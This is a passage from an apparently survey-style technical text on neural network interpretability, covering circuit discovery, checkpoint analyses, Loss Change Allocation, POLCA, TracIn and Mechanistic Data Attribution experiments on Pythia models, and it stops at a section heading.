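Researchers now tend to look for circuits, groups of components that together produce a behaviour, and to use single-component scores to propose candidates. Gong and colleagues look for missing backups by measuring each head's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a known part of the circuit. Heads whose effect grows are the likely backups. In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a documented backup above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. A gradient version of the same comparison did almost as well, so the improvement comes from comparing the two states. However, the researcher has to know which part to remove, and on other tasks the ranking agreed only weakly with measured repair, with an average correlation of 0.12.

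One way to propose a circuit with less computation is to group heads that tend to be active on the same inputs. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, tested such groups by ablating them and comparing the damage with that from ablating random sets of heads of the same size. The groups passed in two ordinary language models with about a billion parameters each. In a third model, which sends each word through only some of its parts, the grouping passed a careful statistical check, but ablating the group improved the model's predictions. Each test used only five random sets. In one of the successful cases, the intact model was right just 1% of the time, so there was little correct behaviour for ablation to disrupt.

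Ablating many heads together can also have effects that a list of important heads would not predict. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small harmed performance on the name task less than ablating only the 26 heads in the known circuit. With the circuit ablated, the remaining heads evidently pushed the output towards the wrong name.

### The origin of a component

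Two networks with identical parameters would give identical results in all of these experiments, even if they had learned from different data. Shah and colleagues come closest to linking components to training data. They planted a small blue square in half of a classifier's training images of aeroplanes, and adding the square to test images then cut accuracy from 89% to 37%. Ablating 25 filters restored accuracy to 84%, so the effect of the square was concentrated in a small part of the network. But they found the filters by comparing images with and without the square, which they could do because they had planted it. The ablations could not have revealed which training images were responsible.

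Interventions on a trained network also cannot explain why a component exists. The researchers who first described the backup heads in GPT-2 small suspected dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so encourages redundancy. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, since their model was trained without dropout and still repaired itself. They speculate that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would make backups useful during training even if they serve no purpose afterwards. Testing this would require observing or changing the training.

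## Saved checkpoints and what they show about training

Checkpoints are often the only record of how a component formed. Some researchers repeat one analysis at each checkpoint and compare the results. Others take a change during training, usually a fall in the loss, and divide it among the training steps.

### Repeating an analysis at each checkpoint

One analysis that researchers repeat across checkpoints is probing, in which they train a small classifier to read some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's activations. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023), for example, probes successive checkpoints to identify phases of learning. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) instead compares four checkpoints by how the attention heads respond to small changes in the data.

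A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, give this as a reason to study circuits. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 154 public checkpoints each, covering training on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They searched every checkpoint of models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters for circuits that perform four simple tasks. One was the name task described earlier, and another was completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when everything outside it received activations from an altered prompt.

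The same kinds of head appeared at similar points in training in models of different sizes. In most models, induction heads, which continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and the ability to complete the years followed immediately. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models' improvement on the name task.

Individual heads did not always keep their roles. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main head for finding the next item in a sequence lost that function and another head took it over. The model's performance stayed steady throughout. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may explain this, but they did not test this.

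The algorithm for the name task changed much less than the heads that carried it out. Tigges and colleagues divided the algorithm into steps and measured how much each step depended on the expected kind of head at successive checkpoints. For the final step, the expected heads accounted for more than 70% of the effect of ablating everything that could contribute. An ablation study of one checkpoint may therefore describe the algorithm correctly for most of training, even though its list of heads goes out of date. The evidence covers only simple tasks, and harder ones may allow several algorithms.

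### When a head's attention pattern and its effect disagree

Researchers often date the appearance of a head by its attention pattern, or which earlier words it draws information from. Xu tested whether this date matches when ablating the head starts to do damage. He took heads that had a clear pattern at the end of training and measured their selectivity at earlier checkpoints. Selectivity is how much attention a head gives its usual target compared with a random position, and Xu counted a pattern as formed when it reached 30. He then ablated the whole group of heads and compared the damage with that from ablating random groups, as in the tests on finished networks.

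| Model and checkpoint | Usual target of the heads | Selectivity | Result of ablation, compared with random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, step 1,000 | first token | 0.6 | accuracy 6.1 standard deviations lower |
| Pythia 1B, step 1,000 | first token | 3.1 | accuracy 1.9 lower, loss 2.6 higher |
| Pythia 1B, step 512 | previous token | 74 | loss 5.4 lower, so predictions improved |

In OLMo 1B, the first-token heads mattered to the model's accuracy before they attended to the first token more than to others. In Pythia 1B, the previous-token heads already attended strongly to the previous token at step 512, but ablating them did no damage. In OLMoE, the selectivity of the first-token heads rose from about 30 to 187 between 419 and 838 billion training tokens, while the damage from ablating them hardly changed.

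These results are a good reason not to date a head's function by its attention pattern. They are weaker evidence about the order of events. The two opposite cases involve different kinds of head in different models, and Xu reports no later ablation of the Pythia previous-token heads, so it is unclear when, or whether, they began to matter. Because ablation removes everything a head does, the OLMo heads may also have had a different function at step 1,000 than they did later. The effect on OLMo's loss was within the range of the random groups, of which Xu again used only five.

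This problem is less likely to affect the dates that Tigges and colleagues report, because at each checkpoint they scored only heads that already belonged to the circuit.

### Loss Change Allocation

Repeated analyses describe the network before and after a change, without accounting for the steps in between. Loss Change Allocation (LCA), the method of Lan and colleagues from the first section, does this accounting. For parameter i at step t, the score is

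LCA(t, i) = (∂L/∂θᵢ at θₜ) × (θᵢ after the step − θᵢ before it),

where L is the loss on the whole training set. A negative score means that the parameter's movement lowered the loss. Because the formula uses only the slope at the start of the step, the scores add up to the change in loss only roughly.

In the two-parameter model from the first section, each parameter had a gradient of −0.25 and moved by 0.125. Multiplying the two gives each a score of −0.0313. The scores sum to −0.0625, but the loss fell by only 0.0505 because the slope flattened during the step. Lan and colleagues correct this by also measuring the gradient halfway through the step and at its end, then averaging the three with weights of 1, 4 and 1. The gradients are −0.25, −0.2065 and −0.1367, which average to −0.2021. Each parameter then has a score of −0.0253, and the two scores add up to the true change in loss.

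The correction matters far more in real networks. For a small ResNet image classifier, the uncorrected scores overstated the total fall in loss by nearly 1,200%, while the corrected scores were within 0.04% of the actual figure. The correction requires computing several gradients over the whole training set at every step, so Lan and colleagues tested LCA only on small image classifiers.

They found that in a typical step only 50% to 58% of the parameters moved in a way that lowered the loss, depending on the network and optimiser. The rest raised it. No fixed group of parameters was responsible for lowering the loss, since each one helped in about half of the steps. In the ResNet, parameters reversed direction every 6.7 steps on average, which is too often to see in checkpoints saved a thousand steps apart. A parameter's total score is therefore the small remainder left after its positive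 and negative contributions mostly cancel.

LCA connects the training trajectory to the components, because its scores can be added up over a neuron or a layer. It leaves out the training data, because it doesn't trace the parameters' movement back to the examples in each batch that caused it.

### POLCA

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) extended LCA to look for abrupt improvements that the overall loss curve hides. If many small skills appear abruptly but at different times, their average is a smooth curve. Such improvements include the onset of grokking, when a network suddenly generalises long after memorising its training examples.

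Their method, Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), scores each example separately and replaces single parameters with directions. A direction is a particular combination of changes to many parameters at once. For example x, direction b and step t, the score is approximately

POLCA(x, b, t) = (slope of the loss on x along b) × (distance moved along b) + ½ × (curvature along b) × (distance moved along b)².

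The second term is needed because the researchers choose the directions in which the loss has the most curvature, which they find from the Hessian at successive checkpoints. They then sum the scores over time to get one curve for each example and direction, and group examples whose curves have similar shapes.

To test the method, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a small transformer to add three-digit numbers. They looked for groups of output digits that all required carrying a 1 from the previous column. The grouping did not use labels for this skill.

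| What the curves measure | Share of carries in the purest group | Share of groups with an abrupt change after the overall loss had levelled off |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each digit | 51% | 0% |
| LCA | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |

The first column of results favours POLCA somewhat, because POLCA regroups the digits for every direction and so has more chances to produce one pure group. But in the second direction alone, one group was 90% carries, so the skill was visible without searching many directions. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 directions that lowered the loss had at least one group with a simple grammatical description.

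POLCA scores individual examples, but it does not attribute anything to training data. The examples in the arithmetic experiment were held-out problems, so the scores show which problems benefited from a movement of the parameters, not which training examples caused it. Eichin and colleagues make this criticism of both LCA and POLCA. POLCA is also less specific than LCA about components, since one direction may involve parameters from every layer and, as Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge, may mix several concepts.

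### TracIn

TracIn, by contrast, follows individual training examples along the trajectory. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, developed it in three stages:

1. Suppose each step uses one training example. The ideal influence of example z on test example z′ is the total fall in the loss on z′ over all the steps that used z. Added over all training examples, these influences equal the whole fall in the loss on z′.
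2. Most training uses batches, and the fall in loss does not divide naturally among the members of a batch. For small steps, the share of z is approximately η∇ℓ(θₜ, z)·∇ℓ(θₜ, z′), divided by the batch size if the batch loss is an average. Here η is the learning rate and ℓ is the loss on one example. The dot product is positive when a step that lowers the loss on z also lowers it on z′.
3. Few researchers save the parameters at every step, so the practical version, TracInCP, adds up η∇ℓ(θ, z)·∇ℓ(θ, z′) over the saved checkpoints only.

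The two-parameter model shows how TracIn relates to LCA. Take a test question with x = 2 and a correct answer of 2. The learning rate is 0.5, and at the start the gradient for each parameter is −1.5 on this question, −0.375 on example A and 0.125 on example B. Multiplying these numbers gives the fall in the test loss credited to each example through each parameter:

| | Through a | Through b | Sum |
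|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 0.2813 | 0.2813 | 0.5625 |
| Example B | −0.0938 | −0.0938 | −0.1875 |
| Sum | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.3750 |

The true fall is 0.3823. TracIn gives the sums on the right, which attribute a decrease in the loss to A and an increase to B but do not show which parameter was involved. If we applied LCA to this question without the correction and reversed the sign, it would give the sums at the bottom. The four numbers in the middle connect examples to parameters, but both methods report only sums of them.

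Pruthi and colleagues checked the approximation in the second stage on a handwritten-digit classifier. The predicted and actual changes in test loss at individual steps had a correlation of 0.978. They also mislabelled 10% of an image classifier's training examples and ranked each example by its influence on its own loss. More than 80% of the mislabelled images were in the first fifth of TracIn's ranking, compared with less than half for influence functions. This shows that TracIn is good at finding errors in a dataset, but gives little evidence about whether it can explain a prediction on a new image.

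The choice of checkpoints affects the estimates. In the image classifier, the 30th checkpoint picked out more mislabelled deer and frogs, while the 150th picked out more mislabelled trucks, probably because the network learned these classes at different times. In the digit classifier, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full calculation better than the last one, because gradients are small once the loss has levelled off. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, also warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. Researchers often use only the last checkpoint to save computation, according to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024), but this leaves out the rest of the training trajectory.

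Even with many checkpoints, TracInCP loses some information about when each example was used in training. Unlike the full method, it gives two copies of an example identical scores, because it evaluates both at the same checkpoints. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points this out and counts it as an advantage for estimating an example's average influence over many runs, but it is a drawback for explaining one particular run.

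The usual formula also assumes plain gradient descent, so a researcher would have to rederive it to include the delayed effects that examples have under AdamW.

### Why snapshots do not identify causes

Tigges and colleagues are "reasonably sure" that the heads they tracked are responsible for the improvement in performance, because the heads contribute most to the tasks and appear when performance improves or just before. Their ablations support the claim that the models use these heads. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because the heads and the improvement may have a common cause.

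For example, the similar timing across model sizes could result from what the Pythia models have in common. They learn from the same dataset, and *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2024) notes that they also share an optimiser, a general architecture and the order of the data. If one kind of text produces both induction heads and some other improvement, the two will coincide in every Pythia model, whether or not one depends on the other. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the models may learn common tasks first because the data contains more of them. Pythia's data order is probably not the whole explanation for induction heads, since earlier work found them at 2 to 5 billion tokens in other models. But only training runs that vary the data could distinguish between these possibilities.

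Checkpoints are also too far apart to settle the order of fast events. After step 1,000, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and each step uses about 2.1 million tokens. The checkpoints closest to the appearance of induction heads are at roughly 1.1, 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens. If a head and an ability both appear between two of these, researchers cannot tell from the checkpoints which came first. Comparing the two checkpoints also does not show which of the billion or more tokens in between made the difference, even when researchers know exactly what those tokens were.

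Recording every step would establish the order of changes but not their causes. Lan and colleagues had a complete record of their ResNet, and the LCA scores showed that the first and last layers both raised the loss over the course of training. Freezing the last layer at its starting values improved the final loss, as its score would suggest, but freezing the first did not, because the other layers then reduced the loss by less.

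## Why the three lines of work grew apart, and the case for joining them

Lan and colleagues recorded every step of their training runs, so they could have scored the training examples as well as the parameters, but they scored only the parameters. Researchers in the other perspectives are usually just as selective, and surveys, histories and position papers suggest four possible reasons. The fields began in different disciplines, produce results with different uses, need different access to a model, and test their answers differently.

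### Different origins

Data attribution grew out of statistical work on outliers in linear regression, according to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey by Hammoudeh and Lowd. For example, the best-fitting line through four points on y = 2x, at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, has a slope of 2. Adding a fifth point at x = 5, y = 1.2 lowers the slope to 0.24. Statisticians wanted to find such points without refitting the line once for every point. The field also grew out of work on pricing data, which is why some researchers call it data valuation.

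Component research had a different aim, which was to find the algorithm a network runs, and scores for components were only a step towards it. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the name "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in 2020 in a series of posts on circuits in image classifiers. He wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected a classification. Olah's group later compared its work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

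In 2021 the group turned to language models, whose internals researchers in natural language processing had studied since about 2016. Many of the newcomers were worried about existential risk from AI. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on forums and chat servers, and some argued against publishing at all because it might speed up dangerous capabilities. Members of the older community complained that the newcomers were reinventing its methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that "mechanistic" often describes who wrote a paper rather than its methods. For example, a popular guide from 2022 classed activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to the ROME paper, but did not class the paper itself as mechanistic.

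Zhang and colleagues cite this history as evidence that research on features, data and components is fragmented. But the history in *Mechanistic?* concerns two groups that both study the inside of networks, and it does not cover data attribution. It shows that separate forums and funders can keep researchers apart even when their methods are alike, which may also be true of data researchers.

Of the three subjects, the training trajectory is the least clearly studied by a community of its own. Saphra and Wiegreffe list training dynamics among the typical interests of the newer group, but add that the older one has studied them too. Data researchers also use the trajectory, but mostly to score examples. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) distinguishes static methods, which use only the final model, from dynamic ones such as TracIn, which also use gradients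 from earlier in training. Static methods can miss highly influential examples that look unimportant by the end of training, a problem called "influence fading".

Some researchers work on both data and components. Ilyas introduced datamodels and is a co-author of COAR. He also organised the 2023 workshop *Attributing Model Behavior at Scale (ATTRIB)* with Bolukbasi, Engstrom and colleagues. Its programme included Rushing, McGrath and Nanda, who have studied self-repair, and Wang and Jia, who adapted a game-theoretic score to training data. Nguyen, Malladi and colleagues held the workshop again in 2024 and described data, subcomponents and choices of algorithm as parts of a single problem. The different origins of these lines of work therefore explain their separate vocabularies better than they explain why the work is still mostly separate.

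### Uses, access and tests

Data attribution is useful to people who own, buy or clean data. Ma (2025) lists detecting unsafe training data and compensating copyright holders among its applications. A score for an attention head would not help anyone decide how much to pay a publisher, but someone who wants to disable a behaviour without retraining needs to know which parts of the network are involved in it.

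These uses overlap more than they once did. An engineer who wants to remove a bias can filter the data or change the network, and would benefit from comparing the two. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues) proposes judging all interpretability research by whether it enables concrete decisions outside the field. In its essay *Intentional design*, the company Goodfire says it wants to use interpretability tools to control what a model learns from each training example. That would require knowing how examples affect components, though the essay describes a goal and not a result.

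Access is a better explanation, at least for large models. Ablation requires only the finished network, while retraining requires the data and a great deal of computation. *dattri* (2024), which describes a software library for data attribution, notes that some tests of these methods take hundreds or thousands of retrained models, so the library supplies models that its developers have already trained. Checkpoints also take up a lot of storage. A billion-parameter model, at four bytes per parameter, takes up 4 gigabytes, so saving it at each of 100,000 steps would take 400 terabytes. Eichin and colleagues accept that saving every step is infeasible for large models and use a sample of the steps.

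But access can't explain the division in research on small models, which researchers can train and record for themselves, or on Pythia, whose training data and checkpoints are both public. Tigges and colleagues followed circuits through Pythia's checkpoints but didn't trace the circuits to the data.

The three fields' tests of success are more alike than they seem. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers in each field keep only the high-scoring factors to see whether the behaviour survives, or remove them to see whether it disappears. The LDS is a version of the first test, and leave-one-out retraining is a version of the second. However, the results are not comparable across fields. MAGIC's predictions correlated better with the measured effects than COAR's did, but we cannot infer from this which field understands its models better.

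Data valuation is also judged by fairness, which no deletion experiment can check. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* argues that the Shapley value's fairness conditions determine which framework to use.

The fields probably stay apart today mainly because each has its own tests. A researcher who measured how one training example changed one attention head would have no standard benchmark for validating the measurement. Ranking separate tests as the main cause is a judgement from indirect evidence, since the histories and surveys do not compare the four explanations.

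### The argument from development

In *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, Saphra argues that it is hard to tell a useful analysis from a pleasing story without considering how a model developed. She draws an analogy with Europeans who once believed that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was showing hospitality to a guest. Only the evolution of the cuckoo's behaviour revealed that the bird was being tricked. A pattern inside a network may similarly be left over from early training, or be a side effect of it. Ablation does not always reveal this, because removing part of a network puts it in unfamiliar conditions, where it may behave erratically.

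In one of Saphra's examples, words that are close together in a sentence's syntactic structure also have similar internal representations in some language models. The models may be grouping words by grammar, or the words may just occur together often, as "football" and "match" do. She thinks the history of training makes the first explanation more credible for some models, because they learn short-range patterns first and then learn long-range ones more easily when they can build them from familiar short phrases.

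Saphra's conclusion is more modest than the title suggests. She grants that causal claims require interventions and that some claims require no history. For example, Shah and colleagues' finding about the filters that respond to the blue square is true regardless of how those filters arose. History matters more for claims about why a component exists or whether it still serves its apparent purpose. Saphra recommends repeating an analysis at several checkpoints, which would connect the study of components to the training trajectory but not to the data.

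*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues for including the data as well. Two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers in different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs. The paper therefore calls for a statistical theory of how structure in the data relates to structure in the model, and how both affect generalisation.

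### A common set of techniques

Zhang and colleagues argue for joining the fields because feature, data and component attribution share three techniques: perturbation, gradients and linear approximation. In their view, the fields differ mainly in what they apply the techniques to. The table paraphrases part of their classification, including the three cells they left empty.

| Technique | Input features | Training data | Components |
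|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or replace something | Cover part of an image with a grey square | Leave-one-out retraining | Causal tracing |
| Use game-theoretic values other than Shapley's | Five methods | Data Banzhaf | *empty* |
| Learn which factors to keep | Train a network to mask pixels | *empty* | Search for a smaller network that does the task |
| Use first derivatives | Gradient for each pixel | Product of training and test gradients | Attribution patching |
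| Use second derivatives | Integrated Hessians | Influence functions | *empty* |
| Follow a path | Integrated Gradients | TracIn | Path patching with gradients |
| Fit a linear model | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

The methods in the last row are the most alike. All three can fit an equation of the form

output ≈ b + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ,

where each m is 1 if a factor is present and 0 if it is absent, and each w is that factor's score. In LIME, which explains single predictions, m shows whether a feature such as a word stayed in the input. Datamodels and COAR do the same for training examples and components.

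The row on paths is much looser. Integrated Gradients moves the input in a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the input itself, and adds up the gradients along the way. TracIn's path is the training trajectory. In path patching, a path is a route from one component to another inside the network. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions differ. EAP-IG, one of the methods in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), is a closer counterpart to Integrated Gradients. It scores components by averaging gradients along a straight line between the corrupted and clean inputs.

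The table puts TracIn and related methods under training data, so it has no place for methods that follow training without scoring examples, such as LCA or tracking circuits across checkpoints. Eichin and colleagues treat the training trajectory as a separate perspective and score each training step, but they leave out input features. The two proposals for unification therefore overlap only on data and components.

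### The empty cells

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the empty cells show where one field could borrow from another. At least one of these suggestions has since worked out. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, apply second derivatives to components. To the usual attribution patching estimate for a change δ in an activation, they add the term

½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the table of second derivatives of the output with respect to that activation. They never compute the whole table, because a second backward pass gives the product Hδ directly. For large changes, they divide δ into several equal steps and apply the correction at each one. On the language model Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

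Earlier remedies used the component's own curvature. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes instead from how the rest of the network responds. Across three model families, the whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the component's, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

The new correction can also fail. In the earlier example, where the output is capped at 1 and one head supplies an internal sum of 2, both the slope and the curvature are zero at the start, so a single correction would still give the head a score of zero. Five steps would recover 0.8 of the true effect of 1. A hard cap is an extreme case, since the paper's guarantees assume a smooth function.

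A 2020 method, DVRL, arguably already filled the cell for learning which training examples to keep. It trains a second model to give each training example a probability of selection, and rewards that model when the selected examples improve performance on a validation set. Zhang and colleagues, who describe DVRL in an appendix, class it as reinforcement learning, but the probabilities work much like a mask.

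The remaining cell also has a close match, COAR. Data Banzhaf averages an example's contribution over all subsets of the data with equal weight. If COAR ablated each component independently with a probability of one half, its regression would estimate the same kind of average for components. It ablates only 5% or 10% of them at a time, so its scores are closer to a weighted average that favours nearly intact networks. The interaction search in *ProxySPEX* connects the fields more directly, since it works on all three kinds of factor.

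### From shared technique to shared theory

Methods in the same row can still compute mathematically different quantities. Influence functions and the correction by Zhang and Wang both use a Hessian, but for different purposes. The influence function is a first derivative with respect to an example's weight, as *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) also describes it, and computing it involves inverting the Hessian of the training loss. Zhang and Wang use the Hessian of the output, without inverting it, to correct for the size of a change in one activation while all the parameters stay fixed. A proof that one method is accurate would therefore not show that the other is.

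In other cases the methods do share a theory. Integrated Gradients and LCA both rely on the fact that the total change in a smooth function along a path equals the sum of the changes due to each variable, so each method's scores add up to the total change. The path runs through input values in Integrated Gradients and through parameter values in LCA.

Zhang and colleagues cite a stronger result for input features, from Han and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that eight methods, including LIME and Integrated Gradients, all approximate the network around one input with a simple linear model. The methods differ only in which nearby inputs they use and how they measure the error, which helps explain why they can disagree about the same prediction. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that data and component attribution may also be approximations of this kind. This would be harder to establish for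 data than for components, because the results of retraining, unlike those of ablation, vary with the random seed.

### The case for separate fields

Zhang and colleagues discuss the opposing view that the fields have benefited from developing independently and will continue to do so. Each has natural comparisons outside attribution. Researchers can compare data attribution with other ways of selecting a small but representative dataset, and component attribution with other ways of pruning a network.

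A narrow question also makes progress easier to measure. The ICML tutorial *Data Attribution at Scale* connects much of the field to one classic statistical problem, predicting how a model would change if it were refitted with different weights on the data. Researchers can work on this problem without knowing anything about attention heads. They also have the LDS as a common measure, which let Ilyas and Engstrom show a clear improvement over earlier methods. There is no equally settled measure for a combined account of data, components and training.

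Useful techniques have also spread between the fields while they remained separate. COAR closely resembles datamodels, and Zhang and Wang cite earlier uses of curvature for both features and training data. Shared techniques are therefore a good reason for researchers to read each other's papers, but not a strong reason to combine their fields.

The case for joining them is stronger where the separate methods share a weakness. Leave-one-out retraining misses duplicate training examples, and single ablations miss backup heads, because removing one factor has little effect while the other remains. Each group of researchers has found its own remedies, and a common theory of interactions could help both predict when each remedy will work.

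Some questions also need more than one perspective, such as which training examples produced a particular attention head. Applying the same technique first to the data and then to the components does not answer that question. In the two-parameter model, many different sets of four numbers would give the same TracIn and LCA totals, so even perfect scores from both methods would not show how much each example contributed through each parameter.

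## Experiments that combine two perspectives

To find out which training examples produced a particular attention head, researchers need a score for each pair of an example and a head. Several groups have obtained such scores, or something close to them, by applying a method from one field to the objects that another field studies. None of them derived the combination from a single account of training, so each experiment is subject to the approximations in the methods it combines.

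### Early combinations

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, divided influence among the layers of large language models. If one treats the layers as independent, the Hessian in the influence function splits into one block per layer, and the influence becomes a sum with one term per layer:

influence ≈ −(g₁ᵀC₁⁻¹h₁ + g₂ᵀC₂⁻¹h₂ + …).

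For each layer, g is the gradient of the behaviour, h is the gradient of the loss on the training example, and C is the layer's block of the Hessian plus damping. On average, the layers contributed about equally. But passages influential through the lowest and highest layers tended to share wording with the prompt, while those influential through the middle layers were related to it more abstractly.

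Grosse and colleagues computed influence scores only for the MLP layers, so the scores do not cover attention heads. They also expected influence functions to miss the formation of complex circuits, because the formula describes small changes around the trained parameters.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied components and the training trajectory together. An induction head relies on an earlier head that attends to the previous token. It must also find the right place in the text and copy what is there. The researchers trained small transformers on synthetic data while clamping some activations, or holding them at chosen values so that the network did not have to learn that step. One clamp made a first-layer head always attend to the previous token. Most versions of this clamp made the network's sudden improvement only slightly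 earlier or later, which suggests that learning this step was not the main cause of the delay before the improvement. Clamping can therefore test dependencies that researchers can only infer from saved checkpoints, but it does not identify the responsible training examples.

*Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) presents a third combination, joining data attribution with feature attribution. It shows which features of a training example and of a test input are relevant to a prediction, but leaves out components and the training trajectory.

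### The EK-FAC approximation

Grosse and colleagues could work with such large models because they used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which later work on attention heads has adopted. In one head of Pythia-14M, the smallest Pythia model, the two matrices that determine where the head attends have 8,192 parameters between them. The Hessian for these parameters alone has 67 million entries. EK-FAC avoids computing it in three steps:

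1. It replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which includes the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but ignores the curvature of the network itself. This matrix never has negative curvature, so adding damping guarantees an inverse.
2. At each position in a text, the gradient for a weight is the product of the input to that weight and an error signal at its output. EK-FAC assumes that inputs and error signals vary independently. One small table for the inputs and another for the error signals then replace the large one. For the Pythia head, they have 20,480 entries in total.
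3. The independence assumption is often wrong, so the two tables misjudge how strongly the loss curves. EK-FAC keeps the directions they imply but measures the actual size of the gradients along each direction.

*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) tested these approximations on small networks that classify images of digits. Closer approximations to the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores, and most of the error came from the inaccurate sizes that the third step corrects.

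### Mechanistic Data Attribution

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used influence functions for the purpose that Grosse and colleagues had doubted, and then retrained models to check the results. Their method, MDA, has five steps:

1. Choose a head and follow its behaviour through closely spaced checkpoints to find the window of training in which it forms.
2. Restrict the influence function to the head's own parameters.
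3. Replace the test loss with a probe, which is a measure of the head's function. For a previous-token head, the probe is the average attention it gives to the preceding token in random sequences. For an induction head, it is how much the head's output directly raises the score of the correct next token when a random sequence repeats.
4. Score every training sample in the window. The score estimates how much the probe would rise if the sample had slightly more weight.
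5. Retrain the model with the high-scoring samples deleted or duplicated.

An attention head's query and key matrices determine where it attends, and its value and output matrices determine what it passes on. Chen and colleagues compute the curvature for the query and key matrices jointly, because attention depends on their product. For an induction head, they add the resulting score to separate scores for the value and output matrices.

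They tested the method on both kinds of head in the four smallest Pythia models, keeping the original settings, random seeds and data order. To delete a sample, they left it in the training batch but ignored its gradient. To duplicate samples, they inserted extra copies at a chosen step. As controls, they deleted or inserted the same number of random samples. The table shows the design for induction heads.

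| Model | Training steps analysed | Samples scored | Samples deleted | Samples duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 (9.8%) | 100,000 (9.8%) |
| Pythia-31M | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 (9.8%) | 120,000 (9.8%) |
| Pythia-70M | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 (9.8%) | 100,000 (9.8%) |
| Pythia-160M | 0–799 | 819,200 | 80,000 (9.8%) | 100,000 (12.2%) |

Chen and colleagues say the interventions affect at most 10% of the samples, though the last entry slightly exceeds that. These are percentages of the samples in the window, which covers less than 1% of Pythia's full training.

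### What retraining showed

Deleting the high-scoring samples delayed or weakened the heads in all four models, while deleting random samples had little effect. Duplicating the high-scoring samples made the heads form sooner than duplicating random ones did. Chen and colleagues mostly measured the heads by their attention patterns, which can be misleading, as Xu's ablations showed. But in Pythia-14M they also ablated the induction head during training and measured how far the correct token's score fell. The deletion, duplication and control runs ranked in the same order on this measure as on attention patterns.

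Many of the high-scoring samples for induction heads were extremely repetitive, including XML files, LaTeX, database records and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". This makes sense because induction heads continue repeated patterns, but a simple search for repetition might have worked as well. To test this, Chen and colleagues built a control set with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens, matched for the source and predictability of the text. The samples chosen by MDA still had a stronger effect. They were also more effective than samples chosen by a probe that measured only where the head attends, without its output.

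The samples seem to promote induction heads in general rather than one particular head. In Pythia-14M, samples chosen for one induction head also scored highly for the others, and deleting or duplicating them affected those heads too. In Pythia-160M, the interventions weakened some heads and strengthened others, and one head's induction score fell by 0.26. MDA can therefore help explain why a model acquired induction heads at a certain time, but not why one particular head became an induction head rather than another.

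After both deletion and duplication, the heads eventually reached similar scores. Chen and colleagues conclude that the selected samples affect how quickly a head forms, while whether it eventually forms depends on the training data as a whole. Even when they ignored the gradients of a random 95% of the samples in the window, the induction score still rose. This is the problem of redundant examples on a larger scale. Copying helps predict so much of the text that removing a tenth of the samples has only a temporary effect, however useful those samples were while the head was forming.

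The same redundancy lets researchers generate useful data. Chen and colleagues gave the 2,000 highest-scoring samples from Pythia-14M to a language model, which extracted about 900 patterns and wrote programs to generate new text from them. Inserting this text raised the induction scores of all four models by 10% to 16% at the end of the window. In Pythia-160M, patterns from the 14M model raised the score by 9.8%, compared with 2.6% for patterns from the 160M model itself. This is a single comparison, but if the result holds more widely, researchers could use a small model to choose data for a large one.

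Chen and colleagues also applied MDA to OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, which took 80 and 384 GPU-hours respectively. The top samples included lists of similar phrases, tables of months and values, and fragments of code, and they interpret all of these as a more abstract kind of repetition. They did not retrain these models, so there is no evidence yet that the samples influenced the heads.

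### The link to in-context learning

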